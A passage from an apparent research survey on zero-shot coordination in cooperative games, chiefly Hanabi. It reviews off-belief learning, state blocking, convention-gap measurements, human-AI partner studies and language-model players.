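Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, identified a more general gap: several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard. Suppose an eleventh lever pays 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is also 0.9, and it is also unlike every other lever, so one Other-Play agent may choose it while another chooses the lever that always pays 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaks,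 so they concluded that the problem itself needed restating.

### Off-belief learning, step by step

A second approach starts from how a player interprets the partner's past moves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to choose its moves as if everything that had already happened came from some fixed base policy, $\pi_0$. The usual base policy picks moves at random. Training then goes as follows:

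1. The base policy plays many games. From these, a separate network learns to estimate which cards a player may be holding, given what that player has seen.
2. The agent being trained, $\pi_1$, reaches some point in a real game. The network samples a possible hand for it, which creates a *fictitious state*: one that fits everything the agent has observed, on the assumption that earlier moves were random.
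3. The program tries out the agent's move in that fictitious state and lets the partner reply using $\pi_1$, not $\pi_0$.
4. The agent updates its estimate of the move's value from the fictitious result, and the real game continues.

If $h$ is what a player has seen so far and $g$ is a full history of the game that fits it, the agent values its position as

$$\sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(g).$$

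The probability $P$ is calculated as if the base policy had chosen all past actions, while $V_{\pi_1}(g)$ is the expected score after history $g$ if play is competent from then on.

A partner who moves at random has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content. Suppose someone tells it "this card is green" before anyone has played a green card. Only a green 1 would be playable, and three of the ten green cards are 1s. Ignoring the cards in view, the agent puts the chance that its card is playable at 30% and doesn't play it. A player who shared the convention that colour hints mark playable cards would play it at once.

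Hu and colleagues also tested the method on a smaller game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn the pair 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns them 0.5 points.

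Self-play agents learn to signal with the light and always get 10 with their own copies. When agents from different runs are paired, half the pairs share a code and get 10, and the other half get −10. A level 1 agent in Bob's position treats the light as random, so guessing is worth 0 on average and he declines. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game and $10 - 5 = 5$ from removing the barrier. She removes it, as does every other agent trained this way. If she assumed that Bob's *future* moves were random too, she would not remove it, because she would be spending 5 points to show the animal to someone who guesses blindly. Agents trained on that assumption took the 1 point.

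At higher levels, agents again interpret their partner's moves. The base policy for level 2 is level 1 instead of random play, so the agent reads past moves as those of a partner who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If that partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base policy, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each base policy leads to a single next policy, so in theory separate runs must agree.

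The next table gives their Hanabi scores, with Other-Play retrained on the same kind of network for comparison. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with "Color Bot", which learned to rely on colour hints because its trainers rewarded those hints early on.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 |
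| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 |

At level 1, a pair can get almost 21 points from literal information alone. The other three or so points come from inferring more from a partner's moves. Fukushima and Puphal found that these agents' plays succeed more often than the odds based on literal information, by 1.57 percentage points at level 1 and 21.68 at level 5.

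High cross-play scores don't guarantee good play with partners that use other conventions, as the last column shows. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently settle on number hints, so they do well with each other and badly with a partner that relies on colours. Off-belief agents are more flexible, but even at level 4 they score only 14.46 with a number-hinting partner and 16.76 with a program trained to imitate human games.

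Off-belief learning reduces to ordinary self-play when two players move at the same time and the game then ends, because there are no past moves to reinterpret. It would therefore not help the two drivers choose a side of the road. The designers could have the players choose in turn, hiding the first choice from the second player, but they would have to agree on who goes first. Hu and colleagues add that their agents can't form new conventions during a game, which people often do.

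### How little an agent needs to know about its partner

Both methods give the agent some model of how a partner might differ from it. More recent work suggests that high cross-play scores don't require such a model. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play and changed one setting, the bonus an agent earns during training for keeping its choices random. A large bonus stops accidental choices from becoming conventions. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. In Hanabi, this gave nearly perfect cross-play scores and beat all earlier specialised methods, including Other-Play and off-belief learning.

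A large enough bonus provably leads every run to the same policy, though not necessarily to a good one. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced very poor play. Even where the method works, agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners because they have all learned the same policy, and they have never played with a partner unlike themselves.

Such agents come from the same computer code, whereas real designers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai by varying technical details of the training program. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions 4.85, so the details hardly mattered. But all the versions used Other-Play, so the result doesn't show how they would do with a partner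 trained by another method.

Language models have no agreed training method to rely on. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several of them the cat-and-dog game and told them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners. Most pairs of different models scored far below the 5 points they could have guaranteed. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, although it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read "light on" as the dog and called that the natural convention. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution.

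When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Giving all the models the same written principles of coordination worked much better, and they then consistently took the safe 5 points. More capable models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

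### Finding a convention together

Avoiding arbitrary choices doesn't help when the task requires one. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) designed the Card Alignment Game to show this. Two agents score only if they privately pick the same one of five cards. The cards are interchangeable, so none stands out as the 0.9 lever did. Other-Play agents match one time in five, the same rate as guessing.

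People in this position would look at a card and watch where the other person looked, and Benintendi and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability. At each step, an agent receives a map of the parts of the picture that its partner's network has just attended to. Training rewards the agent for attending to the object its partner will attend to next, and uses Other-Play's shuffling so that the pair can't coordinate by always favouring one colour. After seven steps, agents from separate runs chose the same card 82% of the time. Without the shuffling, the shared map or the focus on objects, they did no better than chance.

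Shared attention helped less in a version of Overcooked where only one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from what the first one carries. Average cross-play scores were 132 with shared attention, 125 with a high randomness bonus and 117 with Other-Play alone. Benintendi and colleagues tested only pairs of machines. A human partner has no attention map to transmit and would need some substitute, such as eye tracking.

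Sriraman and colleagues doubt that people settle on the neutral solutions Other-Play is designed to find, since human conventions often come from personal history. Their method, ConventionPlay, prepares an agent for partners who already have conventions. It first trains agents that each follow a single convention and groups them by how well they score together. It then trains partners that can follow some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both kinds and learns to test whether a new partner can switch to a better convention before settling for the partner's current one.

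Sriraman and colleagues tried this in a repeated matching game, in a task where two agents meet at one of six landmarks, and in a simulated workshop where they divide up the use of tools. When some conventions earned higher rewards than others, ConventionPlay scored 10–50% higher than earlier methods with flexible partners and up to 5% lower with inflexible ones. It scored lower with inflexible partners because it spent time testing whether they would switch conventions. In the matching game, this took three to six rounds, while most of the other methods adopted the partner's convention after one to three.

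State blocking changes the partners instead. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train partners that lose points for entering certain states, such as standing on a particular square. If $R$ is the official reward, $\tilde{S}$ the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty, a partner's reward in the basic version is

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha B,$$

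where $B$ equals 1 if the partner's move takes it into a state in $\tilde{S}$ and 0 otherwise. Partners with different blocked states learn different ways of doing the job. The main agent practises with them and with copies of itself, without being told which states are blocked, and earns only the official reward.

In one test, four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their copies and 77 in cross-play. State blocking scored 982 with copies and 957 in cross-play, where the best competing method, which was population-based, scored 236. In Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, state blocking raised the cross-play score from 41 to 316. It also did best in all five kitchens in a study with 40 human players, who rated it the smoothest partner.

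### Where a partner's wishes would have to appear

Agents that score well in these tests have solved a problem that the best programs of 2019 could not solve. But in every case their only reward is the official score. A partner may differ from them in labels, habits or abilities, but these differences don't change what counts as a good result.

The hidden recipe in Overcooked is only an apparent exception. One cook has to work out from the other's behaviour which dish to make, but the recipe is a fact about the task. Both cooks earn the same points for making the right dish, and whether the informed cook likes it has no effect on the game.

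ConventionPlay comes closer. Sriraman and colleagues describe their agent as uncertain about "which equilibrium its partner prefers", but their model doesn't allow for a preference that differs from the score. It treats a partner who sticks to a low-scoring convention as unable to follow a higher-scoring one. A person might stick to it because they like it, as Chris likes the opera. The agent would then spend several rounds trying to steer them away from it, and if they gave way, that would count as a success.

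State blocking goes further, because the partner has a hidden reward during training. A cook who loses points for standing by the stove behaves much like a cook who hates standing there, and the main agent learns to expect this and work around it. But the cook's penalty doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, so the agent still gains by driving the cook to the stove if that produces more soup. Rewarding the agent according to $\tilde{R}$ instead would test whether it can serve a partner whose wishes it has to infer.

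A defender of these tests can reply that an assistant must be able to cope with unfamiliar partners to be useful. It may know what a cook wants and still be little help if the two keep bumping into each other. Hu and colleagues made a similar point about Other-Play in 2020, arguing that agents that can't coordinate with another run of their own training method are unlikely to coordinate with people. Hayler and colleagues consider success in their small games necessary for real-world coordination, but not sufficient.

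The reply is a good reason to run the tests, and it explains why a low score should worry anyone who plans to have an agent work with strangers. But a high score still isn't evidence about values, because an agent that cares only about points can score as well as one that cares about its partner. A low score isn't evidence of bad values either, since the mismatched Hanabi agents of 2019 were all trying to reach the maximum score of 25.

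Requiring zero-shot success may be too strict for some jobs, even as a precondition. A new colleague who needs a week to learn the office's habits can still be very helpful in the second week. Bard and colleagues proposed a less strict test, in which the agent first sees ten games that its future partners have played among themselves. The agent could then learn their conventions, but its only goal would still be the official score.

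## Hanabi with human partners

Most people who play Hanabi with a stranger already have some idea of what a hint should mean, and they may care about more than the final score. Games between machines can't reveal either. Researchers have studied how people interpret hints by comparing their plays with the hints' literal content, and what people care about by asking which partner they preferred.

### The convention gap

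*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far players beat the odds that the rules alone would give them. Before each play, a program works through every hand the player could be holding, given the hints so far and the cards in view. The play's literal failure probability, $\hat{p}$, is the chance that the chosen card won't fit on any stack. The calculation takes each hint literally, ignoring any reason the partner may have had for giving it.

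In their example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves these copies unaccounted for:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
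| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight remaining cards would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only one time in eight, their failure rate would be 50 percentage points lower.

The convention gap is the average of this difference over all $N$ plays:

$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

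where $y_i$ is 1 if play $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on how the cards fell only through the literal result of each choice, such as which cards a hint points out.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, meaning the moves so far and the cards in view.

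The proof uses Bayes' rule. Under the second condition, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices under every deal that fits the record. Those choices therefore give the player no reason to favour one deal over another, as is assumed in the literal calculation.

A partner could meet the second condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or number. Real partners constantly break it because they prefer to hint cards that can be played. If the shuffle is fair and nobody is passing information outside the game, a gap therefore shows that the partner's choice of hints conveyed something beyond the hints' literal content, but not that the two players shared a convention. In one simulation, a program that played whatever card its partner had hinted reached a gap of 15.5 percentage points with a partner that hinted playable cards, a habit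 that is hardly arbitrary in Lewis's sense.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because a player who only plays cards that are certain to fit will have one however informative the partner's hints are.

### People with people and people with programs

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The first contains 425 games between people on hanab.live, a public website. The second contains 2,040 games in which people played with one of three AI partners. For the third, they simulated 4,900 games among seven programs that follow hand-written rules. (The gaps below come from unrounded figures.)

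| Players | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners, people's plays only | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI with AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People playing together chose cards that, by their literal failure probability, should have failed almost a third of the time, but nearly all of them succeeded. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose, so they were not just picking the safest card available.

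The biggest difference was on cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs rarely played these cards, but when they did, they beat the literal odds by 46.2 percentage points. People with AI partners did 12.2 points worse than the odds. They may have inferred messages that the programs' hints didn't contain, although the negative gap alone doesn't prove this.

The figure for AI pairs is weak evidence about AI in general, because 82% of those programs' plays were certain to succeed. Learned agents can have large convention gaps. In off-belief learning, level 1 agents read past moves literally, and agents at each later level read more into them. Across the five levels, the gap rose from 1.6 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 percentage points. Level 5 agents played much riskier cards than level 1 agents, with an average literal failure probability of 24.1% against 7.8%, yet their plays failed less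 often (2.4% against 6.3%). These agents learned without human games, and their only reward was the official score. A player can therefore have a large convention gap without knowing anything about what people want.

### Three partners with different ideas of a useful hint

The games between people and AI partners come from an experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017). Their paper analyses 1,211 games by 224 people, and the public collection that Fukushima and colleagues used is larger. The three AI partners all play a card when they are certain it will fit, but they differ in how they use hints:

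- *Outer* tells its partner something new about a playable card, if it can. Otherwise it gives a random hint that adds information.
- *Intentional* first decides what it wants the person to do with each card, such as play it, discard it or keep it. It then predicts how the person would react to each possible hint, and picks the hint whose predicted result fits its plan best.
- *Full* chooses hints in the same way, and also assumes that the person's hints are requests to play or discard the cards they point to.

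The program predicts that a person who has just received a hint about a card will play it if it could fit, and otherwise will discard it if it seems expendable. Eger and colleagues based this prediction on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being relevant and avoiding ambiguity.

People took similar risks with all three partners, but the results were very different:

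| AI partner | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in percentage points | Failures when playing straight after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |

Taken literally, Outer's hints were slightly more informative than those of the other two programs, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the person's hand, compared with about 36%. But people expected hints to be suggestions, and Outer's often weren't. Among people who had played with more than one of the programs, the gap was also larger for Full and Intentional than for Outer, by 16 to 19 percentage points.

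Two enthusiasts supplied 53% of all the human plays. When Fukushima and colleagues gave every participant equal weight, the overall gap fell only slightly, from 16.4 to 14.6 percentage points. They don't claim that Full is better than Intentional. Full had the larger gap on the main measure, but people scored highest with Intentional. If losing all three lives counts as zero, they averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer.

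These results are good evidence that people look for the intention behind a hint, and that a program can help them by choosing its hints with an intention. But these intentions are about which card to play next. Eger and colleagues assume that the person wants a higher score, and their program never has to test that assumption.

### Pointing at one card to mean another

Eger and colleagues also assumed that nobody would point to one card to get another played, because that would be ambiguous, but experienced players do this in a move called the finesse. A hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card, from a position in the hand that both players know in advance.

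When Fukushima and Puphal broke the convention gap down by situation, the clearest difference between people and off-belief agents was the finesse, in which someone plays a card that no hint has touched immediately after a colour hint about another card. They found 193 cases in the hanab.live games. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 of off-belief learning rarely makes such a play, and when it does, its failure rate is only about 6 percentage points lower than the literal content would predict.

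In more ordinary situations, people and agents perform similarly. When playing a card right after a colour hint about it, people succeed 40.9 percentage points more often than chance, and level 5 agents succeed 40.3 points more often than chance. Fukushima and Puphal suspect that off-belief agents can't learn the finesse because they interpret every hint through a fixed earlier policy. If that policy never used a hint about one card to mean another, the next level has no reason to interpret a hint that way.

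People on hanab.live have a larger gap than Level 5 but average fewer points per game (18.52 against 24.16), so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The human players use a richer set of conventions and also lose more games.

Fukushima and Puphal then tested how much level 5 depends on its conventions by forbidding it to play a card in the eight common situations that contributed most to its gap. It had to take its next-best move instead. Blocking the play in one situation at a time lowered its score by at most 0.39 points per game, and the eight separate losses added up to 0.77. Blocking it in all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84.

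The agent can partly get round a narrow block, because some of the plays it has to skip come back a turn or more later. Waiting still has a price. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked every play made straight after a colour hint, many of those plays reappeared a turn later, but the score fell by 2.03 points. Forbidding the agent ever to play a card that hints had identified only by colour cost 5.77 points. An experimenter who disables one convention and sees the score hold up therefore shouldn't conclude that the agent was managing without conventions. (The agents had no chance to retrain after the blocks, so the costs might shrink with practice. Nobody has run the experiment on people.)

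The human games come from hanab.live, where players publish a system of conventions and teach it to newcomers. The gap of 26.2 percentage points therefore describes trained enthusiasts and is probably larger than it would be among casual players. A second collection of human games, which Dizdarević and colleagues released with their benchmark, shows almost the same pattern, but it comes from the same community. The logs also don't show whether some players chatted or read meaning into each other's pauses, which would break the third condition of the proof.

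The teaching is useful evidence on the question of values. Fukushima and Puphal picked out pairs who were nearly strangers, with one game together in the collection and at most two games each. The gap for these pairs was still 22.1 percentage points. The players had little chance to learn about each other, but a shared system was enough for them to coordinate.

### Equal scores and a clear favourite

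In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked people whether they enjoyed the game, which records of play don't show. Each of the 29 participants played three games with Other-Play, which was trained with shuffled colours to prevent private codes, and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. At the time, Other-Play was the best learned agent for unfamiliar partners, and SmartBot was the best rule-based agent. The partner changed half-way through, and participants weren't told which program they were playing with.

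Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play to score higher and to be more popular. They found no significant difference in score ($p = 0.71$), although a study of this size could have missed a modest one. At the end, participants said they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and found it more reliable and better at Hanabi. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent, and some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

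The 10 less experienced players rated the two programs about equally after each game. The 19 more experienced players gave SmartBot similar ratings to those the less experienced players gave it, but rated Other-Play much lower. The dislike of Other-Play therefore came mainly from people who already had ideas about how Hanabi should be played.

Three participants each scored 24 points, one short of perfect, in a game with Other-Play. Over three games with each agent, the first participant totaled 57 points with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, the second 68 and 48, and the third 70 and 35. Yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

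Both programs are now old, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a current agent. It still shows that an agent's score may not match its human partner's opinion of it.

### Staying close to human play

A natural response to these complaints is to make the agent play more like a person. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, did this with about 240,000 games from BoardGameArena, a website for online board games. Their agent, piKL3, took three steps:

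1. They cloned the human players, and then used search to produce stronger versions that still played in a recognisably human way. This gave them model partners at several levels of skill.
2. They trained an agent to play well with those models, with a penalty for moves that people rarely make.
3. During real games, the agent also looked ahead to avoid serious blunders in situations it hadn't met in training.

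In the second step, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_{h}(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the score it expects after the action, $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that the cloned human would take it, and $\lambda$ sets how much human-likeness counts. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Suppose that one move promises 20.1 points but people make it only 1% of the time, while another promises 20.0 and people make it 60% of the time. The first is worth about 19.64 by this formula and the second about 19.95, so the agent makes the more human move. It would make the unusual one only if it promised at least 0.41 points more.

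Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people of mixed ability to test piKL3. Each played one game with piKL3, one with a simpler agent trained to play well with the plain clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Nobody knew who their partner was. Losing all three lives meant a score of zero.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
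|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents did better overall than the human experts, but the margins of error are wide (about 1.3 to 1.5 points even in the bottom row), and the two agents' scores are too close to tell which agent is better.

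The experts averaged 23.14 with other experts and 9.12 with beginners. Beginners' mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap, because the same beginners averaged more than 14 with either program. It also seems unlikely that the experts cared less about winning when their partner was a beginner. More likely, they gave hints that only another expert would understand. With only 17 beginners, this evidence is suggestive, but it is consistent with hanab.live, where good players rely on a system that outsiders haven't learned.

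In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and knew which one they were facing. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.097$ and $p = 0.058$).

Hu and colleagues paid these experts 60 cents for every point. This was a sensible way to get them to play seriously, but it also gave them a reason to share the agent's goal of a high score. Giving up points for anything else, such as a more interesting game, would have cost them money.

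The penalty for unusual moves pushes the agent to do what people usually do, whether or not they like doing it, so it still doesn't account for such wishes. If most players on BoardGameArena had a habit they found tedious, the agent would learn it too.

### Why people disliked Other-Play

Siu and colleagues' participants disliked Other-Play, even though it scored as well as the partner they preferred. Their dislike would be evidence about values if they felt that Other-Play didn't care what they wanted, but about conventions if they just couldn't predict what it would do.

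Most of the details suggest that the problem was predictability. People complained that Other-Play ignored their hints and gave hints they couldn't follow. Other-Play can also keep private codes about the fifth card that no human partner would guess. The split by experience also fits, because people who have played for years expect a hint to mean something definite and notice when it doesn't, while novices have fewer expectations. It is less clear why novices wouldn't have minded an uncaring partner.

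The three participants who scored 24 seem to support the other reading. If they had wanted only points, they should have preferred the partner that earned them more. Perhaps they also wanted their hints to be taken seriously, and for one of them this mattered more than a lead of 29 points over three games. In that case, the official score didn't capture everything they wanted, and Other-Play had no way to provide what it left out, because its training rewarded only the score.

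But a simpler explanation for those three is that participants generally thought SmartBot was the better player. Scores in Hanabi depend heavily on the order of the cards, so someone who did well with Other-Play could reasonably attribute it to luck and expect SmartBot to do better in the long run. Even a person who cared only about points might then prefer SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues cite a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Someone could lack that trust because the agent has the wrong goals or because its moves make no sense to them, and answers to the question about trust don't show which. Eger and colleagues had earlier found that people who thought their AI partner played more intentionally also liked it more (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This result doesn't separate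 the two explanations either, and people who enjoyed the game may have rated everything highly. Questionnaires have become more careful since. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales for how cooperative a partner seems, partly from games in which 94 people each played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based program and a learned one.

The dislike of Other-Play is therefore good evidence that experienced players found it unpredictable, and weaker evidence that they wanted something besides points. It isn't evidence that SmartBot had better values. People liked SmartBot even though it follows fixed rules and has no model of what its partner enjoys.

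An experiment could separate the explanations by first teaching people Other-Play's conventions and showing them its average score over many games. If experienced players could predict both partners, knew that both scored equally well, and still preferred SmartBot, neither confusion nor hope of a higher score could explain their preference.

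## Hanabi with imitated players and language models

Siu and colleagues compared two programs. Adding a third would have required new human players, whose skill might have differed. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which Dizdarević and colleagues released in 2025, avoids this problem by using human proxies, so every program tested plays with the same partners.

### Partners built from game records

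The proxies were built from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. All the players used the H-Group conventions, a published system that is more a set of techniques than a single strategy. Under one convention, a player's next discard is the oldest card that no hint has touched. Under another, if that card is a 5, the partner should protect it with a number hint, because a colour hint could look like a request to play it. The rules of Hanabi don't require either practice.

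Each proxy began as a clone of these players, which Dizdarević and colleagues then refined through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from its original habits. The refinement minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$ is the usual training loss for improving the score, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's probabilities for the next move have moved from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other.

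The clones needed this refinement because they played badly in situations missing from the records. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. After refinement, all four proxies scored zero in at most 0.4% of games, and the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

Entrants get 3,079 of the human games to learn from, but not the proxies. They register their experiment in advance and then have a single run of 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player games, played with the proxies through an online interface. This stops them from adjusting an agent until it suits these partners.

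### How the proxies compare with people

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies' choices with people's moves in games that neither the proxies nor the clones had trained on. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and their four likeliest choices included it 95% of the time. The plain clones' first choices matched more often, by 3 and 8 percentage points. The proxies also played well with the clones. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, close to the human rate of 47%. In one game that the researchers annotated move by move, the proxies followed the conventions 88% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

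An agent refined without the penalty for drifting still played well with a copy of itself, but it matched only 33% of people's moves and played badly with the clone it had started from.

All these checks compare moves with other moves. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the "ultimate validation" would be to have people play with the proxies and with other people, and to compare their scores and experiences. The lowest score in the two-player records is 1, so they include no game in which the players lost all their lives, and the average score is 23.09. The proxies therefore imitate enthusiasts in games that went reasonably well.

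### Scoring well without human data

The next table gives the first two-player results. For comparison, the proxies average 22.76 when they play with each other.

| Candidate | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone refined by self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
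| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone alone | 2.12 | 0 |

A "best response" is an agent trained to score well with a clone as its partner. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. The candidates that used human data learned from only 1,000 two-player games, which explains why the clone alone did so badly.

The winner, off-belief learning, used no human records, so it had no opportunity to learn what players on hanab.live do or want. It still scored within two points of the proxies' own average. The most likely reason is that many of the community's conventions are sensible ways to use scarce hints, and an agent can arrive at compatible ones by itself.

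More records help the methods that use them. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the best response with a clone built from the entire collection, its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59. The agent pursued the same official score in both cases, and the only change was a better model of its partner's habits.

Being better at predicting a partner's moves also doesn't necessarily make an agent a better partner. Clones trained on the 1,000 games predicted 46% of people's moves in unseen games, while the best-response agents predicted 25%. Yet the clones scored 2.12 with the proxies, and the best-response agents scored 19.41. An agent may roughly predict what its partner would do in its place and still blunder as soon as the game reaches an unfamiliar situation.

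### Giving DeepSeek-R1 the conventions

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. A basic prompt described the state of the game, and a longer one added a summary of the beginner-level H-Group conventions.

| | Basic prompt | With conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, mean | 5.43 | 9.91 |
| Two players, median | 0 | 0 |
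| Three players, mean | 14.38 | 14.62 |
| Three players, median | 18 | 18 |

Both prompts gave R1 the same goal, so a better goal can't explain the two-player gain. The gain suggests that R1 had been losing points because it didn't know its partner's conventions. The score of 5.43, from the prompt that left those conventions out, was therefore poor evidence that R1 was indifferent to its partner.

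But besides conventions, the summary contains general advice to protect cards that have no second copy and not to waste hints, which would help with almost any partner. A fairer comparison would be to give R1 the same general advice with a rival set of conventions and see whether the gain disappears.

The medians show how uneven the results were. Even with the conventions, R1's two-player median over 100 games was 0, so it must have scored zero in at least 51 games. For the mean to reach 9.91, the other games must have averaged at least 20 points.

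With only 100 games per condition, chance could account for some of these differences. Scores range from 0 to 25, so the variance of scores with mean $m$ is at most $m(25-m)$. If the games were independent, the two-player gain of 4.48 points has a 95% margin of error of at most 3.1 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The three-player gain of 0.24 points has a margin of up to 3.4, so the true gain could be useful or zero. The two gains differ by 4.24 points, with a margin of up to 4.6. The actual margins are probably narrower, but the evidence that conventions help more with two players than with three is weak.

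If the contrast is real, the seating may partly explain it. In three-player games, the candidate sometimes controls two of the three seats, so R1 would have had a partner that played the way it did. The published three-player rules prompt also swaps two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, although the description of each turn had them right. This error may have made R1 play less carefully, but it doesn't explain a difference between prompts that share it.

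### Language models with their own copies

In Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the largest such study, 17 language models played Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size. The researchers named their three prompts after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- *Watson* gives the state of the game and what hints have directly revealed about each card.
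- *Sherlock* adds a list of what each card could still be, along with strategy advice and an instruction to work out the probabilities.
- *Mycroft* takes the list away, so the model must keep its own notes from turn to turn.

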